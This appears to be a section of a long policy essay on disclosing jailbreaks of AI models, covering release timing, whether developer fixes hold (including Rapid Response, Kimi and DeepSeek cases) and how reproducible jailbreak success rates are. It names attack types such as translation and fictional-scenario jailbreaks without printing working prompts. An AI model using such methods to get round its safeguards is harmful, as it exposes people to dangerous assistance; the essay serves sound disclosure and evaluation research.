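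*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts the information from a biological safety test into levels. The research question, the general method and the study's limitations belong in the public level. More detailed methods and fully specified accounts of the threat go only to trusted networks.

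The Forum treats the publication of some items, including the main findings and the names of the models tested, as dependent on the results. A high-level finding would normally be public, but one that confirms an exploitable vulnerability in a model may be too sensitive to publish. A universal jailbreak for biological questions could easily fall into this category. The Forum presents these as general recommendations and invited comment on them, so they are not binding, but a developer could still cite them to justify saying nothing about a jailbreak.

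Government institutes have reached a more open version of the same view. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to state why they designed a test, what it covers and where its results apply. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarises the piece as a case for maximum transparency, with "selective disclosure" of the most sensitive details. Evaluators would withhold insights about jailbreaks and test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

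The Canadian institute's reasons for secrecy are misuse and data contamination. Contamination occurs when test material gets into the training data of later models. A model may then refuse the published prompts because it has seen them but remain just as vulnerable to new ones, so its test score will make it look safer than it is. Contamination would be a reason for secrecy even if no attacker read the paper.

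Chao and colleagues want developers to train on published prompts. Both sides have a point, because training on a prompt may make a model more resistant but also make that prompt useless for measuring resistance. Transluce's exception for evaluation integrity is a sensible compromise, because it lets the evaluator share some prompts for repairs and keep others for testing.

EBRC (2024), a consortium of engineering biologists, advised the US government's AI safety institute on testing biological models. It recommended against spreading results widely until developers had been given enough opportunity to patch the tested models and any others highly likely to share the flaw. It added that flaws which resist patching need separate consideration. EBRC did not recommend permanent secrecy, but if publication had to wait for a patch, a flaw that could not be patched would stay secret permanently.

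Secrecy hinders defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology, so the case for restricted release is weaker for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports support the premise that dangerous people want jailbreaks, but also suggest that some of them use jailbreaks without relying on research papers.

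Critics of restricted release object that outsiders have to trust a result they cannot check, and that "safety" is a convenient excuse for a developer that has been slow to act. The best reply is that a researcher can withhold the prompt and still publish almost everything else. She can name the models, give the success rates and dates, explain the scoring and let independent people examine the materials under conditions. A developer that had ignored her report for six months could not hide behind that kind of secrecy. (The technical arrangements for such checks are the subject of a later section.)

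In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks AI companies to let evaluators who work inside them release their findings and evidence to the public. The Forum would allow redaction to protect security, public safety and a few other interests, but only for a limited time. Gleave signed the letter, although the agreement that he and Barton-Cooper propose would keep full prompts confidential with no stated end. The two positions are consistent if "evidence" need not include a working prompt, but the letter does not specify whether it must. On its evaluation practice page, the UK AISI also calls it an open question what evaluators should share about worrying capabilities.

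### One jailbreak under each view

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets three models to answer questions about biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Alder and Birch are hosted models from rival companies. Cedar is an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded and several companies host.

The researcher notifies all three developers on 1 March and finishes her paper on 15 March. Alder's developer blocks the jailbreak on 20 March. Cedar's developer releases a more resistant version on 10 April, but the older copies remain in use. On 30 April, 60 days after the notice, Birch's developer is still testing a new classifier. The table shows what the researcher would release under each view. Timed release has two columns because Transluce's exceptions make a large difference.

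| Date | Open release | Timed release without exceptions | Timed release on Transluce's terms | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Prompts and results to the three developers | The same, with a deadline of 30 April | The same, and perhaps details to companies that host Cedar | Prompts and results to the three developers |
| 15 March | Paper, prompts, code and model outputs to everyone | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing yet, or the paper without its working materials |
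| 30 April | Everything is already public | Paper, prompts, code and model outputs to everyone | The finding, with details that are safe to share; the working prompt probably stays private | Success rates, scoring method, dates of notice and fixes |
| Later | Nothing left to release | Nothing left to release | More detail if the danger passes | Prompts and code to vetted applicants only |

Under open release, anyone can use the jailbreak on all three models from 15 March. Alder's users are exposed for five days and Birch's for more than six weeks, while old copies of Cedar remain vulnerable for as long as people use them. But every company that runs Cedar learns of the problem on 15 March and can add a filter, including companies the researcher has never heard of. Other scientists can start checking her results the same day. If she followed the reasoning of Chao and colleagues closely, she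 might limit her test requests to fraud and leave out the biological answers, but attackers would still have a prompt that worked for biological questions.

Timed release without exceptions protects Alder's users completely if nobody else finds the jailbreak before 20 March, but Birch's users lose their protection on 30 April. The researcher could give Birch's developer another month, but if she publishes the prompt for Alder on schedule, attackers will try it on Birch. So she has to choose one date for everybody, as CERT/CC did in its multi-company case. No extension will fix the old copies of Cedar.

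Transluce designed its exceptions for this kind of difficulty. Because nobody can patch the existing copies of Cedar, the prompt is a strong candidate for the exception for dangerous information. The same prompt works on Alder and Birch, so publishing it for those models would also reveal how to jailbreak Cedar. One downloadable model on the list is therefore enough to turn a 60-day embargo on the prompt into an indefinite one. Jailbreaks often work on more than one model, so this could happen regularly.

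Restricted release and Transluce's policy lead to nearly the same publication on 30 April, but for different reasons. Transluce publishes by default and makes an exception for the prompt. A supporter of restricted release would have withheld the prompt even if Cedar had not been affected and Birch's developer had finished its fix. The clearinghouse would have produced a similar result, except that government bodies would also have received the report on 1 March and the researcher would have been paid.

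Neither policy settles whether to name Birch on 30 April. If the researcher names it, attackers learn which hosted model is still worth trying. If she leaves it out, customers may assume Birch is safe, and its developer avoids embarrassment that might have sped up the fix. The Frontier Model Forum's guidelines would let her omit the name. Barton-Cooper faced a similar choice and named the models that were still vulnerable.

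### Where the views part

Supporters of the three views weigh safety and openness differently, but much of their disagreement over Alder, Birch and Cedar is about facts. The case for timed release depends most on whether developers fix jailbreaks after being told about them. If most developers do so within 60 days, the deadline will rarely expose anyone to a working attack, and cases like Birch will be rare. If fixes usually take longer, or block only the reported wording, a fixed date will often make a working attack public.

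The case for open release depends on how much science loses when authors withhold their prompts and code. Chao and colleagues believe the loss is severe enough to hold back work on defences. If other teams can usually confirm a result with their own prompts, or if a few vetted reviewers can catch the important errors, the researcher in the example gives up little by keeping her prompts and code private.

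The case for restricted release depends on how much withholding a jailbreak hinders attackers. Withholding a prompt that took months of specialist work to find may keep it from them for a long time. But if an attacker could assemble an equivalent prompt in an afternoon from public techniques, secrecy would harm scientists and customers while protecting almost nobody.

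## Whether telling the developer first leads to a fix

Timed release makes sense only if developers repair jailbreaks after hearing about them, and some evidently do. FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its tests of GPT-5, and a persuasion benchmark it had disclosed, led OpenAI and Google to make fixes in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It added that many of the problems it finds still have no technical solution. This is FAR.AI's own account of its success. The value of such a fix also depends on what the company changed, because people use "fix" for at least four different outcomes.

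### Four outcomes that people call a fix

The cooking assistant in the earlier example must never give out dessert recipes. A user reports a way of asking that gets it to provide a recipe for any dessert she names. The table shows what the developer might achieve by responding and how someone could test for each outcome.

| Outcome | In the cooking example | Test that would show it | What could still go wrong |
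|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the reported prompt | The assistant refuses the exact message she sent | Send the original prompts again, many times | A small rewording works |
| Blocking close variants | It refuses the same message with new wording or another dessert | Send variants that the developer has never seen | A bigger change to the same method works |
| Blocking the whole class | It refuses that way of asking in any form | Tell skilled testers about the method and the new defence, let them adapt, and compare the effort they need before and after | An unrelated jailbreak works |
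| Reducing harm by monitoring or account bans | It may still give a recipe, but staff notice who is collecting them and close the account | Have testers attempt a whole project and record how far they get before anyone stops them | An attacker needs only one answer, or opens a new account |

Whoever tests a block should send harmless requests as well, because an assistant that refused every question about sugar would pass easily.

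A developer that blocks only the reported prompt can leave many other jailbreaks of the same class working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

Outsiders can't easily assess monitoring. If a researcher reruns her prompts and they still work, she will conclude that the developer did nothing, even if its staff now catch people who use them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals that the company says it identified and disrupted over six months. The report is evidence that Anthropic acts on misuse it detects, but it doesn't show how many operations the company missed. Attackers also keep any answers they received before their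 accounts were closed.

### Google's case against treating jailbreaks as bugs

Google has kept jailbreaks out of its reward programme for years. Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks that users perform in their own sessions and pointed to a separate channel for reporting such content. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes Google's plans for grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other excluded problems. Google kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's view that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

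Google claims that jailbreaks need long-term work and that a bounty is the wrong place to send them. The claim about bounties has some merit, since a programme that pays for each finding could pay for hundreds of versions of one weakness. But a company doing long-term work still needs to know which attacks succeed, and Google's grants suggest that it values outside findings. Its in-product tools are a poor substitute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the thumbs-down button gives no acknowledgement and no way to track a report, while the form for legal complaints includes a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action.

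An experiment suggests that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, which is evidence against the claim about long-term work.

### The Rapid Response experiment

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed in *Rapid Response* that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release. They asked whether a developer could repair its defences quickly each time a new jailbreak appeared. They tested this on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind a separate classifier that screened incoming requests.

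1. The researchers took six known jailbreak strategies and ran each against 100 harmful requests to collect examples.
2. They gave the defence a few successful examples of each strategy, and sometimes only one.
3. A language model wrote imitations of those examples aimed at other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers call this proliferation.
4. They used the imitations, together with harmless queries, to update the defence.
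5. They measured the attack success rate on a fresh set of 100 requests, then on another 100 using altered versions of each strategy that the defence had not seen. They also counted how often the system now refused harmless queries from real ChatGPT users.

Of the five defences tested, retraining the classifier worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% for the original strategies and 93.6% for the altered ones. With cuts of that size, a jailbreak that had worked 60 times in 100 would work about once in 400 attempts in its original form and about once in 26 in an altered form.

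Most of the benefit came from the model-written imitations. Without them, the retrained classifier still let through about 12% of attacks across both test sets, and with the full number it let through about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write them helped less consistently. This is encouraging for disclosure because it suggests that a researcher may need to supply only one good example, rather than hundreds of prompts, if the developer is willing to use computing time on it.

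Another defence in the experiment used text-matching rules, written by a language model, to filter out the attacks. After one example, these rules cut the success rate of the original strategies more than fifteenfold, but they did considerably worse against the altered versions. A developer that tested its fix only on the strategy in the report would have thought the rules nearly as good as retraining.

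After retraining, the classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries. Peng and colleagues caution that this may be partly because the classifier adjusted to the particular queries they used.

### How far the experiment supports the claim

The 93.6% figure is the most relevant to whether a fix will hold, but it is probably optimistic. The researchers chose the altered strategies in advance, so nobody studied the retrained classifier to find a way round it. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks against it. By the standard in the table above, they showed that a developer can block close variants and some more distant ones, but did not run the test for blocking a whole class.

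Peng and colleagues also measured speed by the number of examples needed, not in days. A real company has to read the report, confirm it, retrain the classifier, check that the update doesn't disrupt customers' work and release it. The researchers note that a fast response needs clear procedures and an efficient way to test and deploy changes. Their experiment therefore shows that a quick fix is technically possible, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint is mainly about companies that do not act.

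Any defence that reacts to attacks also comes too late if one answer is enough to cause serious harm. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has sent it, and they say that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate when one answer can do that much harm. Private notice helps because a researcher may supply the example before an attacker uses the method. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging responsible disclosure and running bounties, which is nearly the opposite of Google's conclusion.

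*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production* (2025) argues that lightweight filters on incoming requests have an inherent weakness, and that developers should put more effort into stopping harmful outputs. Peng and colleagues had chosen input filters because these add little delay and let users see the answer as the model writes it. Checking outputs as well may make a fix last longer, but it may also slow the product.

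Anthropic helped fund *Rapid Response*, and developers have an interest in showing that they can deploy imperfect models safely. But the researchers published their benchmark, attacks and scoring code, so others can check the numbers. On balance, the experiment suggests that a developer can do something useful soon after receiving a report. Google could still be right that making models reliably resistant will take years.

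### Whether fixes last

A fix can fail later if the developer releases a new model without it. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked unmodified on every harmful request they tried and took about 15 minutes of effort. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had refused all the same kinds of request when they asked directly.

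DeepSeek had therefore not achieved even the most modest outcome in the table. The model is open-weight, but the researchers tested it through DeepSeek's own hosted service, which the company could have updated. It is less clear what the case shows about notifying developers, because Struppek and colleagues do not say that anyone had reported the jailbreak to DeepSeek, and the company's staff may never have seen the post. The case does show that publishing a jailbreak does not guarantee that the developer will block it.

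A fix at one company may not help users of another company's model. In Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, says a simple jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT also worked on Grok.

Developers could guard against the return of old jailbreaks by keeping every one they receive and testing each new model against all of them before release. Outsiders could do the same with prompts they have kept private. These tests would be more informative than a single retest a week after the fix, since Barton-Cooper found that some developers released vulnerable new models long after he notified them.

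### Reports that drew no substantive answer

A researcher may learn little after sending a report. Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to SpaceXAI, for example, drew only an automated reply. The company could have told him in two lines whether it still needed the embargo.

The other involves Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. In July 2026 Mindgard found that it could jailbreak Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm into giving advice on biological weapons and assassinations. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a summary of the BBC's account, Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again a week later and published its findings on 12 September. That was 47 days after the first email, close to CERT/CC's usual 45. Mindgard says Moonshot made contact only after the BBC approached it for comment in September.

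Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was conducting an internal review and was talking to Mindgard. It also told Mindgard by email that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* points out that the researchers had not established whether the models' advice would work. Moonshot had a fair reason to examine how severe the finding was, but that was a reason to reply in July and ask for the outputs.

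The refusal rate does not address the report, because a jailbreak is meant to work on a model that refuses direct requests. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that a later Kimi model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used one short, reusable jailbreak. They did not retest Mindgard's jailbreak, so Moonshot may have blocked it. Their result does show that a company can report a high refusal rate for a model that is easy to jailbreak.

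### Whether a deadline speeds up the fix

Moonshot's belated contact is consistent with Schneier's view that vendors respond to private notice because they fear publication. But it was a press inquiry that got Moonshot to talk, and there is no public evidence that the inquiry also led to a fix. Anthropic built a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 within three weeks of a government order, which is a clearer example of outside pressure leading to a change, though few researchers could apply similar pressure by having a model switched off.

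The software record is at best suggestive evidence that deadlines speed up repairs. Vendors met Project Zero's deadline for nearly all the flaws it reported, so most of them can work to a date. Testing whether the deadline made them faster would require comparing similar flaws reported with and without one, or the same vendors before and after a deadline changed. Project Zero's planned cuts to its deadline will allow the second comparison. If vendors' typical repair times fall along with the deadline, the case for deadlines will be stronger, although AI tools that help programmers write patches could produce the same trend.

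Even good evidence from software would apply only partly to jailbreaks. A deadline can hurry a developer that knows what to do but has delayed doing it. It helps much less when the developer needs a new training method, or when blocking the jailbreak would also stop legitimate customers from working. Embarrassment may also be a weaker incentive. Customers notice when one company fails to patch a software flaw that its rivals have patched, but testers have jailbroken every leading model, so one more report does less to make a company look worse than its rivals.

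The threat is weaker still if everyone knows that the researcher will never publish the prompt. Under Transluce's 60-day limit, for example, a developer that misses the date might face a public finding without the details an attacker would need. The developer would then be risking its reputation, but not an immediate wave of attacks. That could still be enough to prompt a fix, since customers and regulators can act on a finding.

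An approaching deadline can also tempt a developer to block only the reported prompts and announce a fix. A researcher who has withheld some prompts, as Transluce's policy allows, can try them on the updated model before agreeing that the problem is fixed. If she publishes the result along with the date of the fix, the developer has a reason to address more than the reported prompts.

### Notice when anyone can download the model

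Downloaded copies of an open-weight model remain just as vulnerable throughout an embargo. The embargo may keep the method from some attackers for a few weeks, but it also delays the warning to companies that have built products on the model and could add their own protections.

Notifying the developer can still help a lot. The developer can protect the version it hosts and train the next release to resist the method. Other hosting companies can add classifiers if someone tells them about the jailbreak. These measures don't stop an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware, but large models need expensive equipment, and many people who would misuse one probably rely on a hosted copy. Mindgard believed that a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 could let attackers run code on connected computers and reach the internet from them. The operators of those computers can restrict what the model can do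 on them.

For an open-weight model, a sensible embargo therefore lasts as long as hosts need to add a filter. A researcher might tell the developer and the main hosts about the finding two or three weeks before publishing it.

There is more disagreement about what she should publish at that point. FAR.AI tells developers about flaws they can patch, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community so that companies and policymakers can make informed decisions. Transluce treats the lack of a feasible patch as a reason to withhold dangerous details. The two policies are compatible if researchers share the finding and the success rates with the community but keep the working prompt private. FAR.AI's argument is a strong reason to tell people that a model is unsafe, but most of them do not need the prompt to act on the warning.

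### The missing figures on time to fix

No developer in the cases above has published how long it takes to fix reported jailbreaks. A July article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, complained that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. The US executive order of 2 June directs agencies to develop a benchmarking process for AI models, but the process will be classified, so it is unlikely to give the public this information.

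The public cases are a poor sample and probably make developers look worse than they are. A researcher whose emails go unanswered is free to complain, but one whose jailbreak a company fixed within a week under a bounty's non-disclosure agreement needs permission to say so. Companies could publish the total number of such fixes without revealing any method, so withholding it is hard to justify on safety grounds.

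For each report, a useful record would give the dates of the notice, the first substantive reply and any change, and which of the four outcomes the developer claims. It would also show who retested the fix and whether the jailbreak worked on the next model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would publish some of this, and suggest that regulators could eventually use such data to set mandatory timelines.

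Figures on how long developers take to fix jailbreaks need to account for reports that remain open. If a developer receives ten jailbreaks, fixes four of them in ten days each and has done nothing about the other six after 200 days, it could truthfully announce an average time to fix of ten days. The share of all reports fixed within 30, 60 and 90 days would be harder to make misleading, and would show more directly whether a 60-day embargo is long enough.

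Without the companies' help, researchers can start to test whether disclosure leads to a fix. A researcher who reruns her prompts every week after notifying the developer, along with a few variants the developer hasn't seen, will know roughly when the original prompts stopped working and whether the variants stopped too. She still wouldn't know why, and the developer might close her account for retesting, which is another reason for a safe harbour that covers it.

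## What withheld prompts and code cost reproducibility

Suppose a team reports that its jailbreak succeeded on 60 of 100 harmful requests to a hosted model, but withholds the prompts. Three months later, a second team writes its own prompts from the published description and succeeds on only 35 of the same requests to the same model. Without the original prompts, the second team can't tell whether the original claim was wrong. Chao and colleagues called for open release with this kind of problem in mind.

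### A gap with several explanations

Chance could explain some of the difference, because a rate measured on a limited number of requests is only an estimate. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p* on *n* requests, it runs between the two values of

(*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)) / (1 + z²/*n*), where z = 1.96.

For 60 successes in 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval is about 50–69%. For 35 in 100, it is about 26–45%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. If each team had tried only 20 requests and counted 12 and 7 successes, the rates would still be 60% and 35%, but the intervals would be about 39–78% and 18–57%. With so few requests, the same gap could easily be luck. Readers therefore need the number of requests as well as the percentage.

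The interval doesn't allow for differences in how the teams ran their tests. At least four such differences could produce the gap, and readers need different artefacts to check each one.

| Possible explanation | Artefacts needed to test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer patched the model between the tests | The first team's prompts, the model version and the dates | The original prompts now succeed about 35% of the time, but still reach 60% on the old version |
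| The second team wrote weaker prompts | The first team's prompts and code | The original prompts still succeed about 60% of the time |
| The teams used different judges | The first team's outputs and both judges' instructions | The second team's judge passes only about 35 of the first team's answers |
| The first team made an error | The first team's outputs, scores, settings and code | A recount gives a different total, or the settings turn out to be wrong |

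Researchers can check the judge or the arithmetic with just the saved answers, although some answers may themselves be dangerous. They need the prompts, or someone who has them and is willing to run them again, to tell whether a jailbreak failed to replicate because the model was patched or because the replication was weak.

### Jailbreak Foundry

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how closely researchers can match published results by working from the papers. For *Jailbreak Foundry*, they built a system of AI agents that turns a jailbreak paper into a working program, and applied it to 30 attacks. Usable official code was available for 22 of them.

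1. A planning agent read the paper, its appendices and any official code, and wrote a specification.
2. A coding agent wrote a program from the specification.
3. An auditing agent compared the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and sent it back if anything was missing.
4. The researchers ran the program on the model and test requests used in the paper, with the same judge where feasible, and compared the success rates.
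5. If the new rate was more than 10 points below the published one, another agent looked for the cause and attempted one repair.

The agents took an average of 28 minutes per attack, a speed that would suit attackers as well as scientists.

The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published rates by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with individual results ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. Their average success rate was only 0.26 points higher than the published average, because results above and below the published rates cancel out. A gap of 5.7 points is small. If an attack's true success rate were 85%, two runs on 50 fresh requests each would differ by almost that much on average through chance alone.

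Fang and colleagues printed the rates for every attack, so readers can check the arithmetic. Three of the printed differences do not match the rates beside them, and correcting them raises the mean gap slightly, to 5.9 points.

Some of the researchers' choices made close agreement more likely. They considered only papers that used one of two standard sets of requests, which excluded papers with unusual tests that may be harder to repeat. They also attempted repairs only on attacks that fell well short, which could only raise the average. Without the repairs, the average would have been one to two points below the published rates.

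The target models were also old, mostly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because the researchers wanted to match the original papers. When they ran all 30 attacks on the newer GPT-5.1, with the same requests and judge for each, the average success rate was 29.5%, and individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. A second team can therefore rebuild an attack faithfully and still get a very different success rate on a current model.

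### What the official code added

The 22 attacks with official code averaged about 2 points above their published rates, while the eight that the agents built from the paper alone averaged about 4.5 points below. Ignoring direction, the average gap was slightly larger for the attacks with code, at about 6 points compared with 5. Access to the code seems to have made the rebuilt attacks stronger but no closer to the published results. This comparison is only suggestive because the two groups contain different attacks.

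For a more direct test, Fang and colleagues built five of the attacks both from the paper alone and with the code. The mean success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, a difference of about 20 points. The mean in the original papers was 77.0%.

That is probably an overestimate for jailbreak papers in general. The researchers chose these five attacks partly to include the ones that had exceeded their published rates by the most. Two of the five are variants of one method, and a single attack, which relies on a lot of supporting code, accounts for nearly half the total difference. It succeeded about 51% of the time when the agents had only the paper and 100% of the time, matching the published rate, when they also had the code. For the other four, the versions built from the paper alone were about 6 percentage points from the published rates on average, while those built with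 the code were about 13 points away.

The value of the code therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. For those four attacks, someone checking the published number would have come closer to it without the code. But a developer assessing a model's vulnerability without the code would have underestimated it in all five cases, and by about half in the worst.

The study also does not measure how much withholding prompts harms reproducibility. When a paper included the prompt wording, the agents copied it, so "paper alone" often meant that only the code was missing. A team trying to replicate Bisconti and colleagues or Barton-Cooper would have much less to work with and would probably fall further short of the original results.

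A second team's skill also affects the result. When Fang and colleagues gave the planning to a different language model, the success rate of the attack with the most supporting code fell from 100% to 46%, although the agents had the same paper and code. The second team in the opening example could have got 35% simply because it built the attack badly.

### StrongREJECT and empty successes

Sometimes the method is easy to repeat but the result doesn't hold up. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported that translating harmful requests into less common languages worked on GPT-4 79% of the time. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) re-tested the earlier paper's claimed 43% success rate for one of those languages. The earlier paper had printed the beginning of an answer that appeared to give bomb-making instructions. Souly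 and colleagues read GPT-4's full answers and found them generally vague or incoherent, with nothing usable about explosives.

This finding was qualitative. Souly and colleagues could recreate the attack from its description without the original prompts, but a reader who had only the shortened answer could not have seen the problem.

They then tested how much automatic judges overstate success. Five people rated each of 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared the median rating with the judges' scores on the same scale.

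| Judge | Average score above the human rating |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 |
| Language model asked whether the answer was a refusal | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 rating how harmful the answer was | 0.21 |
| HarmBench, a classifier trained for the purpose | 0.01 |
| StrongREJECT's written scoring instructions | 0.01 |

The StrongREJECT judge scores a refusal as zero. It rates any other answer on how specific and how convincing it is, and averages the two ratings. An answer with no useful content therefore scores very low, whereas a search for refusal phrases counts it as a complete success. The phrase search also ranked the jailbreaks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking was negatively correlated with the human ranking, so a researcher who relied on it would tend to pick the weaker attacks.

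A lenient judge could account for the whole gap between the two teams. Suppose the jailbreak really works 35% of the time, and the first team's judge correctly labels every success but also labels 38% of the failures as successes. The team will then report a success rate of 0.35 + 0.38 × 0.65, or about 60%.

Souly and colleagues explained the empty answers by showing that jailbreaks often make a model less capable. They applied jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and to a model with no safety training, and in both cases the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. This effect is smaller in stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Empty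 answers may therefore inflate the results of new papers less than they did in 2023, though researchers still have to check for them.

Even with better automated judges, readers need the individual answers to check a reported success rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels about 90% of the time on one set and 93% on the other, second to a newer judge called JADES. The judge from JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues' open library, did worse. Its scores on 330 answers, excluding outright refusals, imply that it marked about 85 as successes, including 30 that were not, and missed 18 real ones. These errors partly cancelled out, so its success rate would have been 26%, close to the human figure of 22%. A reader would need the individual answers to discover that more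 than a third of the successes it counted were false.

Mu ran five of the judges, including JailbreakBench's, on the same underlying language model, so they may be more or less accurate in their original form. The researchers who designed JADES also compiled one of the two sets of answers, although JADES did best on both.

### The October 2026 benchmark study

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that results can change greatly even when researchers have all the materials. They ran eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 requests. They scored the answers with a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions.

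| Test | Phrase search | Trained classifier | Model following StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for all eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Translation attacks | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| An attack using fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 2 given each unmodified request 100 times | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The phrase search and the classifier both ranked translation attacks first of the eight methods, while the StrongREJECT-based judge ranked them last. The researchers reviewed 50 of Vicuna's answers to these attacks and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Greater leniency alone doesn't explain the classifier's results, because it counted none of the fictional scenarios as successes.

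The number of attempts also mattered. On Vicuna, one method initially beat another by 64% to 32%. The researchers then gave the second method more attempts and cut the first from five parallel searches to one, so that each could produce at most five answers per request. The first method then lost by 16% to 66%. If a paper withholds its code and does not state how many attempts it allowed, another team could easily reverse the ranking by accident.

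The last row of the table involved no jailbreak. None of the judges recorded a success when the researchers put each request to Llama 2 once. When they asked 100 times and counted a request as successful if any answer passed, the success rate rose to between 50% and 100%, depending on the judge. An informal reading of the answers suggested a rate of about 42%. Some of the increase was real, but judging more answers also creates more chances for error. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed answers, with independent errors, has about a 39% chance of passing at least one of 50 failed answers.

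Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- define success, and state whether the rate counts individual answers or requests with at least one successful answer;
- report the number of attempts, the number of separate searches and the rule for stopping;
- give the unmodified requests as many attempts as the jailbreak gets;
- record the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and check its verdicts against human labels;
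- repeat the whole experiment to see how much the results vary.

They also recommend recording every prompt and answer in order. A researcher can keep that record private and publish almost everything else on the list without helping an attacker. A paper that omits those other details is harder to reproduce, with no safety benefit.

The study has its own limits. The researchers tested three small models, two of them old, and ran the full experiment only once. They did not independently check the accuracy of the StrongREJECT-based judge, and the model behind it also helped to run some of the attacks, so the true rate for translation may not be 2.7%. They also acknowledge that an earlier account of the experiment did not fully specify which answers each judge had scored.

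### Why hosted models may defeat a full release

Anyone can download the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested and run them again. But others might be unable to repeat an experiment on a hosted model, even if the researcher published every prompt, line of code and answer.

Developers change hosted models without telling the public. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how nine companies that offer access to their own models document such changes. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, but only five document how customers can keep using one fixed version, known as a snapshot. Two publish which snapshot each general name currently refers to. None lets outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one described in its published safety tests.

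A paper that gives only a model's general name may not identify the model it tested. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that name several times. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) recommends always using and recording a fixed version, because the parameters, instructions and safety filters behind a general name can change without notice.

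Even if a model version stays the same, its safeguards may change. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a company can change a safety classifier without changing the model's parameters. This may be the most important change for jailbreak research, because developers often respond to a report by adding a classifier, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. If a developer properly fixes a reported jailbreak, nobody can reproduce the result on that service afterwards, whatever the researcher publishes. Successful disclosure therefore normally causes some loss of reproducibility.

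Developers also retire old versions. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that requests to a retired model return an error, and that its replacement may reject old settings, such as the randomness setting. In 14 of 180 confirmed cases where programmers had switched models, the software had hidden the failure by returning an apology, an empty result or a fixed answer. A jailbreak test with the same flaw could count an error as a refusal or, if its judge only searches for refusal phrases, as a successful jailbreak.

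A similar model is a poor substitute for a retired one. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another trained separately with the same data recipe.

Random outputs also make results harder to reproduce. Researchers can often reduce the randomness through the model's settings, but Abraham and Bucknall note that this helps only while the same snapshot remains in use. Souly and colleagues warn that scores from a hosted judge may not be reproducible either if its provider updates it, and they released a small judge that researchers can run on their own computers.

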